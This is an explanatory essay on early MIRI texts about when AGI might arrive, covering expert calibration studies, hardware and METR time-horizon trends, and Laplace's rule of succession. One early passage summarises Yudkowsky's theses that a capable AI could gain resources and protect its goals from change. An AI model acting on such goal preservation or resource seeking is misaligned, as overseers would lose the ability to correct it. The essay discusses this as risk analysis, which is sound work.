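# Arguments for wide uncertainty about AGI arrival dates in early MIRI writing

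## What did MIRI's authors say about when AGI would arrive?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies how to build smarter-than-human machines without disaster. In 2012 and 2013, several authors who worked at or with MIRI wrote about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. They concluded that nobody could predict the decade, and that anyone planning for AGI should spread probability over many decades instead of settling on a date.

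Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI (2013) announced the present name on 30 January 2013. By then the institute had handed its conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and its courses in rational thinking to a separate organisation. It planned to concentrate on research, and its mission was still "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society."

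The arrival date mattered to MIRI because it was the deadline for research on AI goals. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) sets out the reasoning as four theses. First, an AI that can improve its own design may gain ability very fast by human standards, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Second, a highly capable AI could have almost any goal. Third, human values are too complicated to fit into an instruction such as "make humans happy". Fourth, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire matter and energy and to protect its goals from change. If all four theses hold, a great deal depends on whether researchers learn how to give an AI stable and suitable goals before the first such system begins to improve itself. A research programme that needs thirty years is therefore worth much more if AGI is sixty years away than if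 it is ten years away.

Yudkowsky wrote that everyone at MIRI would love to know how much time remained before AGI, and joked that someone who knew the exact year could run up credit card debt just beforehand. But he did not see how MIRI could get strong information about the timing.

### What a forecast of AGI consists of

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote the earliest of the MIRI texts, the 2012 book chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They used "AI" to mean a machine that matches or exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest, which is what AGI means here. The early texts also call this "strong AI" or "human-level AI". The important part of the definition is its breadth. Yudkowsky explains general intelligence by contrasting Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess, with a person, who can learn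 new fields.

The definition of AGI has no sharp boundary. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can know they have walked into the cloud without being able to say which step took them in. Any forecast of "the year of AGI" therefore carries some uncertainty about what counts as AGI, as well as about what will happen.

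An arrival distribution assigns a probability to each year in which AGI might first exist. People usually give only the years by which they think AGI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have arrived. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, collected surveys in this form in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), her notes for readers of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The table shows two of them: the combined result of several surveys of AI researchers that Bostrom reports, and a 2011 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford.

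| Survey | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, as Bostrom reports them | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 53 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 | 122 |

Each figure is the median answer, so a row may not match any one respondent's views, though it is convenient to read it as if it did.

For Bostrom's researchers, the median date, by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2040. Their 80% credible interval, the range of years with an 80% chance of containing the arrival date, runs from 2022 to 2075. Of the remaining probability, 10% falls before 2022 and 10% after 2075, and the latter 10% includes the possibility that AGI never arrives. The interval extends 18 years before the median and 35 years after it. In the 2011 survey, the corresponding gaps are 22 years and 100 years.

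This skew towards late dates makes it hard to summarize a distribution with one number. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AGI early. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AGI arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before considering a given piece of evidence. Suppose a forecaster adopted the first row of the table as a prior in 2014, and 2022 then ended without AGI. The forecaster removes the 10% assigned to the years up to 2022 and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.9 so that they again add up to one. The chance of AGI by 2040 falls from 50% to (50 − 10)/90, or about 44%.

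A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, if a forecaster gives a 10% probability to each of a hundred events, about ten should occur. AGI will arrive for the first time at most once. Its arrival date can count against a forecaster who was nearly certain of something else, but it can't show whether someone's 80% intervals are right 80% of the time. Checking that requires the same person's record on many other questions.

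### The forecasts that came before

Few earlier writers on AGI had given probability distributions for when it would arrive. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He gave no probability for this and did not allow for a much later date.

Other futurists told a single detailed story about the coming decades, invention by invention, again without probabilities. Detail makes such a story more convincing but less likely to be true, because every part has to come true. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of happening as told. Without probabilities, the reader also cannot tell how sure the author was or which failures would count against the forecast.

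In 2012, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI examined a database of 95 dated AI predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They called the field's forecasts "as confident as they are diverse". The experts contradicted one another, and the most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

AI researchers have not always predicted AGI within twenty years. Grace's *Michie and overoptimism*, published by AI Impacts, a project that researches such forecasts, describes a survey from the early 1970s by the British computer scientist Donald Michie. Grace reports that the 63 answers were split fairly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. AI Impacts suggests that the extreme optimism belonged to the field's very early days, and notes that its database of forecasts consists of public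 statements, which tend to be more optimistic than survey answers. In a 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 82% expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years or never to come, though Grace guesses that many respondents were not AI experts.

### The four texts

Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter surveys the case for an intelligence explosion, including when AGI might arrive. They needed to show that AGI was near enough to be worth thinking about, without making the kind of forecast that had failed before. They conclude that it would be a mistake to be 90% confident that AI will arrive within a decade, or to be 90% confident that it will not arrive before the end of the century.

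Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, returned to the subject on 15 May 2013 with an essay for a wider public, *When Will AI Be Created?*. He was responding to a run of confident articles in the press. Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* magazine expected AIs as smart as humans by 2040, and writers at *Forbes* and *The Economist* seemed roughly to agree. According to Grace's notes, Muehlhauser pointed out that informed people's estimates ranged from a few decades to a thousand years, and that different time scales called for different policies. He concluded that we should not be confident that human-level AI is less than 30 years away (before 2043), or that it is more than 100 years away (after 2113). MIRI has since moved a long way from the first of these positions. In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, it still calls the timing uncertain, but says it would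 be surprised if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, were more than twenty years off.

Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI research associate, and Alex Mennen, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to model the uncertainty mathematically. *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen 2013) models the wait until researchers can see clearly how much work remains, rather than the wait until AGI arrives. *New Paper*, MIRI's announcement of the working paper, quotes them comparing AI to an aircraft and saying they wanted to predict when it starts taxiing to the runway, rather than when it takes off. They proposed a Pareto distribution for the wait until that point, which leaves a good deal of probability on very late dates. Perhaps surprisingly, they concluded that such a distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed one with the same median.

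Yudkowsky devotes only about two pages of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a long technical report he last revised on 13 September 2013, to when AGI would arrive. Most of the report concerns how quickly a self-improving AI would gain ability. Towards the end, he rates questions by how useful an answer would be and how likely research is to find one. He thinks knowing the arrival date would be very useful but that research is unlikely to find it. He would rather see work on other questions, such as whether self-improvement would be speeding up or slowing down near the human level. He concludes that nobody in 2013 knew enough to justify a narrow credible interval for the date.

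The four texts broadly agree, but their estimates can't be compared directly because they don't all date the same event. The chapter and Muehlhauser's essay are about human-level AI. Fallenstein and Mennen's event is the point when researchers can first see how much work is left, which should come earlier because they would still have to do that work. Yudkowsky's event is an intelligence explosion, which could come before or after AGI. He thought it an open question whether an AI somewhat less intelligent than people, but better able to modify itself, could start one. The explosion could also come well after AGI, since the researchers in Bostrom's surveys gave only a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and 75% within thirty years.

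### Refusing a forecast, and giving a wide or a narrow one

When MIRI's authors said that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, they meant that the probability is spread over many different decades. Some of their more quotable lines can be misread as saying that it is pointless to give any probabilities at all. Yudkowsky, for example, summarized his position as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He immediately added that even this kind of ignorance has to correspond to some probability distribution over decades, though not a tight one.

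In Yudkowsky's own example, he and the researcher Carl Shulman both had very broad credible intervals, and neither thought the date could be fixed to within a decade. Yet their medians were 45 years apart, and they were trying to find out why. Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion was as likely as not by his median year, while Shulman thought it was less likely than not by then. This was a real disagreement about the world, and two people who declined to give any probabilities could not disagree in this way.

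Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that people need to predict when AI will arrive even though the date is uncertain. People either support work on the risks of AI or they do not, and how well that choice turns out depends partly on whether AI comes soon. Someone who puts the work off because the date is unknown is in practice betting that there is time. It is reasonable to hesitate before giving a number, because a number can lend false authority to a guess and the history of AI forecasts gives good reason to distrust guesses. But people who refuse to state their probabilities are still making the bet, and their refusal makes it harder for others to examine. The argument does not show which probabilities are right, or that they need to be exact.

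A narrow distribution puts most of its probability on a short stretch of years, as Simon's forecast did. The MIRI authors objected to such forecasts, and equally to firm confidence that AGI was more than a century away. It can be hard to tell which kind of forecast someone has given, because people often state only a year. Ord remarks that academics may mean a named year as a median, while most people take it as the point when they may start complaining that nothing has happened. Drum's 2040 could be read either way. The first row of the table above also has a median of 2040, with an 80% interval 53 years wide.

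## Why did they think no forecasting method could narrow the date?

To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how much work remains and how fast people will get through it. In the second section of their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon reviewed the methods people had used and thought that each left at least one of these unknown. They considered expert opinion, trends in computer hardware, progress in what machines can do, the history of evolution, and progress per unit of research effort. They also considered the decades without AGI since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which give a rough starting distribution but no date.

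### Expert opinion

Muehlhauser and Salamon noted that few if any experts expected AGI within five years, and that many expected it by 2050 or 2100. They gave these opinions little weight because people are usually overconfident when they estimate unknown quantities. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, did not yet have a record of forecasting technology well.

Their evidence for overconfidence included a 1982 review by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips, which updated their earlier *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips 1976). In many of the reviewed experiments, people gave a low and a high value for an unknown number, chosen so that they thought the truth had a 1% chance of lying below the range and a 1% chance of lying above it. The truth should then have fallen outside the range 2% of the time,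 but it did so 20% to 50% of the time.

In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tested Harvard business students who already knew the basics of decision analysis. After ten questions they showed the students their results and urged them to spread their extreme values further apart. The students improved on the next ten questions but remained far too confident. In 1973 Thomas Brown gave 31 people historical data, such as eight years of consumer prices for a question about the December 1970 price index. On 11 of Brown's 14 questions, the participants could have avoided every miss by using the data's lowest and highest values as their own extremes. Weather forecasters did very well when Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler asked them about the next day's temperature, but badly when Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein asked about the next several days.

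| Experiment | Quantity | Truth should fall outside the range | Truth fell outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, before feedback | Ten assorted quantities | 2% | 39% |
| Alpert and Raiffa, after feedback | Ten more | 2% | 23% |
| Brown | Fourteen quantities with past data | 2% | 42% |
| Murphy and Winkler, 1974 | Tomorrow's high temperature | 25% | 27% |
| Staël von Holstein, 1971 | Temperature and rain, up to five days ahead | 2% | 30% |

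Muehlhauser and Salamon also relied on *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts barely beat a rule that gives every outcome a one-third chance, and they lost to simple rules that predict the recent past will continue. They did no better in their own fields than outside them. Summaries of the book often leave out that the experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

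Tetlock thinks that reviewers have exaggerated how badly the experts did. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out that the main questions in the 2005 study looked only one to five years ahead, so it provided no direct evidence about longer forecasts. They also report on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear weapons were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would openly acquire them. Their average squared error across all three periods was 0.034, against 0.057 for the others. Specialists in border disputes were no better than others at predicting border changes. The samples were tiny (only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were nuclear specialists), but the results are evidence against the view that expertise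 is always useless over decades. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research into which experts predict well and concluded that AI forecasting lacks most of the conditions that help, such as quick feedback.

Muehlhauser returned to the subject in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The best survey he could find was sent to the hundred most-cited living AI scientists. The median answer for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, but the standard deviation was 110 years. Hardly any forecasters gave enough detail for others to see which number they disagreed about. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo now publish full distributions, which are easier to compare, but there are no earlier arrivals of AGI to check them against.

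### Do the overconfidence studies apply to AGI?

Muehlhauser and Salamon told readers that a gut feeling about when AI will arrive is probably wrong. Whether the experiments support this depends on how wide a range of dates the person has in mind. Alpert and Raiffa's students gave ranges that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the truth, but before feedback only 33% did. If someone equally overconfident gave a 50% range for AGI, they would therefore miss about two times in three. But the students' 98% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time, so a range that wide is more likely right than wrong, even though it is too narrow for the confidence placed in it.

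The students were also answering questions about miscellaneous facts, while some AI forecasters have studied their question for years, so the forecasters might be less overconfident. But Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023) reports that the review's authors later found that overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and few questions are harder than the date of AGI. AI forecasters also don't get the daily feedback that weather forecasters do.

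AGI will also arrive for the first time only once, so forecasters can't learn from earlier arrivals. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that people who learn each outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be well calibrated, while people without such feedback should expect this only if they regard the events as independent. Forecasts about AGI are far from independent, since one unexpected discovery could make a hundred of them wrong together. A person with an excellent record on other subjects could therefore be badly wrong about everything to do with AGI.

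The experiments are therefore a good reason to widen a range of AGI arrival dates, but they don't show how much to widen it or at which end. They are just as much a warning to people who feel sure that AGI is centuries away.

### Hardware trends

Some forecasters estimate how much computation the human brain does, then work out when a computer of that power will be affordable. This gives a date for AGI only if the estimate is right and the software is ready when the hardware is. The novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 forecast used hardware trends, conceded in a 2003 reprint that the software might not be ready by then.

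Muehlhauser and Salamon thought hardware trends were more useful for predicting whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a brain detailed enough to think as the original does. Evolution has already produced the software in that case, and the remaining work is mostly scaling up existing microscopes and simulations. But the computing power required still depends on the level of detail, since simulating the proteins in each cell would take far more than simulating the connections between neurons.

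Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, as Muehlhauser noted in 2015. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a thousandfold difference between estimates moves the date by twenty years. One estimate, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, implied that brain-equivalent computing was already available for about $3 an hour. Another set of assumptions gave dates between 2027 and 2055 for a machine that could compete with a person earning $100 an hour. The $3 estimate shows the weakness of forecasting AGI from hardware, because if it was right, brain-equivalent computing was already available without AGI having been built.

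In the most thorough review of past technology forecasts that Muehlhauser knew of, quantitative trends usually beat expert judgement. But forecasters were extrapolating the power of computers when they wanted to know what AI could do. As of 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, and forecasters argue most about the trend in the performance of AI systems themselves.

### Progress in what machines can do

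A forecaster could instead ask what share of human abilities machines have matched and how quickly they are gaining the rest. Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that nobody knows how to divide up human abilities or how much each one matters. Progress may also be uneven. Someone extrapolating from an infant's progress in calculus might conclude that the child would not learn it until the year 3000, even though the child could go on to learn it in a spurt at seventeen.

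They suggested looking for a measure that improves predictably enough to extrapolate and has a level of performance at which AGI can be expected. They did not name one that met both conditions.

The best-known candidate today comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time a person needs. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take a person, and the AI may finish them in much less than two hours.

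Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. They doubled a little less than twice a year up to 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026). Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, as Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

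In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked much too low. The November figure of a working week was near the top of Cotra's range, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

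The horizon of any one model is very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for that 12-hour model ran from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of the tests and METR had few harder ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Such errors matter less for dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling every 3.6 months, that shifts the date of reaching any given horizon by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

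The pace of future doubling matters much more. Going from a working week to a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires between five and six doublings. That would take 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, and more than three years at seven. Equal growth in the horizon may not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's measure therefore meets the chapter's condition of predictability fairly well a year or two ahead, and much less well beyond that.

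Nobody has shown that any level of performance on METR's tasks implies AGI. AGI has to match people in virtually all domains, but METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work that a computer can mark. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every eight-hour job, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. The tasks it added in November 2026 support this. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

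People who date AGI from time horizons have to supply this condition themselves. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects horizons of about six months by early 2028 if the current pace continues. It guesses that this would be enough to double the speed of research at AI companies, and that human-level AI would follow in 2028 or 2029. The exact level makes only a moderate difference, since requiring a horizon a hundred times longer would add two to four years at the doubling times above. It matters far more whether any horizon on software tasks would be enough, because someone who doubts that can accept METR's whole trend and still expect AGI to be decades away.

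### Evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence by selecting among random variations, without understanding what it was making. Engineers who can plan should need no more trial and error than that, so evolution may put an upper bound on how hard AGI is. To turn that bound into a date, a forecaster would need to know how much trial and error evolution used and when computers could repeat it. Even then, the result would only be a latest date, because AGI could come much earlier if engineers found a shortcut.

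Muehlhauser and Salamon added that an observation selection effect weakens even this bound. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone asking how hard it was to evolve would be on a planet where it had. Engineers might therefore have to repeat evolution's search on a vast number of simulated planets to be sure of matching its success.

The argument from evolution can make AGI seem possible, but in 2026 it still gives no reason to expect it in one decade rather than another. AI has advanced since 2012 mainly by training neural networks on data, and nobody has tried to repeat evolution's whole search.

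### Research effort

Muehlhauser and Salamon suggested that forecasters measure AI progress per unit of research effort instead of per year, then estimate how much effort people will put in. They compared the research to digging a ditch ten kilometres long. If one man digs 100 metres a day, he should finish in 100 days. If twenty equally fast diggers join him, they finish in five, and sooner still if they all take steroids. But a forecaster also needs to know how long the ditch is, and nobody knew how much progress was needed to reach AGI.

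Effort was already rising quickly. Muehlhauser's 2015 review quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who thought industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began. Anyone who projected the yearly progress of earlier decades would have missed this increase.

AI systems now do some AI research. They may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's account of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation. AI companies may therefore be able to measure progress per unit of effort much better than anyone could in 2012, but outsiders can't check the figures, and nobody yet knows how much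 work remains.

### Speed bumps and accelerators

As a last approach, Muehlhauser and Salamon listed things that could change the pace of research. They named four speed bumps:

- an end to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip
- the exhaustion of easy discoveries, so that each new advance takes more work
- a collapse of society through war or some other disaster
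- disinclination, if people decide that building machines more powerful than themselves is unwise.

Their list of accelerators was longer:

- more computing power
- better algorithms
- very large datasets, which had brought the biggest gains in speech recognition and translation
- discoveries about the brain
- more scientists with better tools
- demand for cheap machine workers
- a race between governments or companies to build AGI first.

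They cited the chess program Deep Junior as an example of what better algorithms can do. In 2003 it played at Garry Kasparov's level with a hundredth of the computing power Deep Blue had used in 1997.

It might seem that the two lists cancel out. They may do so for the median date, but they still make the distribution wider. Suppose AGI would take 20, 40 or 80 years at today's pace, with equal chances. Suppose also that the pace is equally likely to halve, stay the same or double. There are then nine equally likely combinations:

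| Wait for AGI | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years | 160 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

The median is still 40 years, but the waits now range from 10 to 160 years instead of 20 to 80. More generally, if W is the number of years of work left at today's pace and s is the future pace as a multiple of today's, the wait is T = W/s, so log T = log W − log s. If W and s are independent, the variance of log T is the sum of the variances of log W and log s, so uncertainty about the pace always adds to the spread. A predictable change of pace would shift the distribution without widening it.

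Some items on the lists overlap. An end to Moore's law and a growing supply of computing power are two possible answers to much the same question, how much computing power will be available, and a forecaster who treated them as separate uncertainties would make the distribution of arrival dates too wide. A forecaster can also narrow the distribution by noticing which changes have already happened. Muehlhauser says that his 2013 essay listed a "tipping point in development incentives" as a possible disruption, and that in retrospect the tipping point may have been under way as he wrote.

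### The Uncertain Future

Salamon had already helped build a tool for combining such uncertainties. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a website where users drew separate probability distributions for how long Moore's law would continue, how much computation it takes to model a brain, and how likely nuclear war or another major disruption was. Users could see what experts thought next to each question. The site combined their answers in a Bayes net, a model of how each factor affects the probabilities of the others, and showed what the answers implied about when AGI would arrive.

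Rayhawk and colleagues wanted to draw people away from the story they found easiest to imagine. For many users, that story turned out to have less than half of the total probability, as one would expect of a story with several uncertain parts. Their tool also let two people who disagreed about AGI find out which part of the question they disagreed on.

There is some evidence that splitting a question into parts can make forecasts worse. In one exercise that Collins describes, Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, then asked again with each outcome divided into detailed scenarios. The probabilities of the scenarios added up to 1.58 on average instead of 1. The Uncertain Future avoided this error because the program calculated the combined probabilities. But users could still exaggerate the chance of each disruption when they thought about it separately, and they had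 to accept the designers' model of how the parts fit together.

Muehlhauser also suspected that people's reasoning about the parts of the problem had not produced their overall dates. When he changed someone's mind about one part in conversation, their date rarely moved. He thought his own forecasts might not come from such reasoning either. His 70% interval in 2015 ran from 10 to 120 years away, but he thought that if he forgot it and someone asked again, he might well say 15 to 90.

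### Does a significant probability this century follow?

After surveying these methods, Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded that there was a significant probability of AGI this century. When they posted a draft for comment, a reader new to the subject could not see how this followed from the survey. Another asked them to give a probability distribution.

People can agree that no method can identify the decade when AGI will arrive and still spread their probability over very different periods. In 2012, someone who spread it evenly over the next 200 years would have given AGI a 44% chance of arriving by 2100, while someone who spread it evenly over 1,000 years would have given it about 9%.

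The published chapter gives three reasons for taking the shorter periods seriously. AI had already passed many difficult tests, several accelerators might soon take effect, and whole brain emulation looked like an engineering problem that people would solve by about 2070. Muehlhauser and Salamon had described a weakness in each reason. Nobody knew how much of the work toward AGI the tests represented, speed bumps could offset the accelerators, and the difficulty of emulation depends on how much detail it needs. They conceded that their conclusion was not scientific but called it reasonable.

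The claim that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2100 is reasonable because it is modest. They never put a number on "significant", but they rejected 90% confidence that AGI would not arrive by then, which means they put its chance above 10%. Disagreeing would require strong evidence that building AGI would take most of a century or more, and none of the methods in the survey supplied any.

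## What do decades without AGI show about the date?

When Muehlhauser and Salamon published their chapter in 2012, AI researchers had tried for 56 years to build thinking machines without reaching AGI. The chapter's eighth footnote contains a small model of what those years of failure imply. The model gives good reason to reject the view that AGI is easy, but most of what it seems to show about the future comes from the forecaster's starting assumptions.

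### The coin model

Suppose that someone tosses the same weighted coin each year, and AGI arrives the first time it lands on "yes". The coin's chance of landing on "yes" is the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. Nobody knows this rate. Muehlhauser and Salamon count the tosses from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field, so by 2012 the coin had landed on "no" 56 times.

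If AGI has a chance p of arriving each year, the chance of 56 years in a row without it is (1 − p)⁵⁶. This is 10⁻⁵⁶ if p is 90%, about 0.3% if p is 10%, about 57% if p is 1%, and almost exactly 100% if p is 0.0001%.

These figures show how well each coin predicts the evidence, and a forecaster combines them with a prior to judge how likely each coin is. Someone who initially thought yearly chances of 10% and 1% equally likely should favour 1% by about 200 to one after 56 failures. But someone who initially thought 1% and 0.0001% equally likely should favour 0.0001% by less than two to one, even though the average wait is a hundred years with the first coin and a million years with the second.

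The 56 years without AGI are therefore strong evidence against a high yearly chance of AGI, but almost no evidence about how low that chance is. They count heavily against optimists such as Herbert Simon, whose twenty-year forecast would have been about 88% likely to come true if the yearly chance were 10%.

### The rule of succession

To get a forecast from the coin model, one needs a prior over the possible coins. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced the same problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day and used a uniform prior, which treats every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This leads to Laplace's rule of succession: after s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is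 the fraction of successes after adding one extra success and one extra failure to the record.

Philosophers have long argued over the rule because it seems to explain why past experience should guide expectations at all. Zabell (1989) traces that debate to see how far probability can explain reasoning from past experience.

For AGI in 2012 there were no successes in 56 trials, so the rule gives a 1/58 chance, or about 1.7%, for the next year. The chance over a longer period takes one more step. After 56 failures, the probability density of each value of p is 57(1 − p)⁵⁶, where the 57 makes the total equal one. If the hazard rate is p, the chance that the next m years also pass without AGI is (1 − p)ᵐ. Averaging this over all values of p gives:

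P(no AGI in m more years) = ∫₀¹ 57(1 − p)⁵⁶⁺ᵐ dp = 57/(57 + m)

The chance of AGI within m more years is therefore m/(57 + m). In 2012, this gave a chance of 30/87, or about 34%, for the next 30 years, and 88/145, or about 61%, by 2100. The median date was 2069, 57 years away. The 80% credible interval ran from 2018 to 2525, or from about 6 to about 513 years away.

The coin never changes, but the forecaster's estimate of the hazard rate falls with every failure, from 1/2 before the first toss to 1/12 after ten failures and 1/58 after 56. The median wait is always one year longer than the time already spent, so each year without AGI makes the median date two years later. The median date was 2069 after 56 failures and 2097 after 70, in 2026. The waiting times very nearly follow a Pareto distribution, whose long tail comes from the possibility that the hazard rate is tiny.

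### How much depends on the prior

A uniform prior on the yearly chance of AGI favors high values, although it looks neutral. It gives a 90% probability that the chance is above 10%, and only a 1% probability that it is below 1%. The 56 failures remove nearly all the weight from the high values, but the very low values began with so little weight that the probability of a yearly chance below 0.1% is still only about 6% afterwards.

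A forecaster who has no idea how hard AGI is might instead give equal weight to yearly chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The same 56 failures then have this effect:

| Yearly chance of AGI | Probability before | Chance of 56 failures | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 25% | 57% | 22.7% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 95% | 37.6% |
| 0.01% | 25% | 99% | 39.6% |

This forecaster gives AGI about a 7% chance of arriving within 30 years and 17% by 2100, compared with 34% and 61% under the uniform prior. Both forecasters use the same evidence and the same model. If the second forecaster adds a fifth coin with a yearly chance of 0.001%, the 30-year figure falls to about 5%. The 56 failures give no reason to leave that coin out.

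Statisticians have several neutral priors, so choosing a more respectable one than Laplace's does not settle the question. The British scientist Harold Jeffreys proposed one that puts more weight than Laplace's on chances close to 0 and 1. It is equivalent to having already seen half a success and half a failure. With Jeffreys's prior, the chance of AGI within 30 years of 2012 is about 19%.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, tried a prior that does not depend on the unit of time. It gives a yearly rate between 1% and 10% the same weight as one between 0.1% and 1%, and as each tenfold range below that, without end. If an event has never happened, this prior puts so much weight on rates close to zero that the formula gives the event no chance of ever happening. Sevilla and Erdil call this absurd and avoid it by adding one imaginary success, as Laplace's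 rule does. After T years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next t years is then t/(T + t), which is almost the same as Laplace's answer. They warn that the imaginary success makes low rates artificially unlikely, so their rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

### The length of a trial and the starting date

According to the chapter's footnote, it hardly matters how often someone tosses the coin. This is correct if the forecaster's prior is about the rate of success per unit of time. A 1% chance each year is the same as a 9.6% chance each decade, so 56 years without AGI are equally likely however one divides them.

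With a uniform prior, the choice of trial length can affect the forecast, because the rule of succession always gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whether it lasts a day or a decade. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in a region for ten years. One counts the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 52% for the same outcome.

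By 2012, the record of years without AGI was long enough to make this difference small. Dividing the 56 years into two trials of 28 years gives a 25% chance of AGI in the next 28 years. Eight trials of seven years give 31%, and yearly or daily trials give 33%. The footnote's claim therefore holds fairly well even for the uniform prior, as long as the trials are much shorter than the record.

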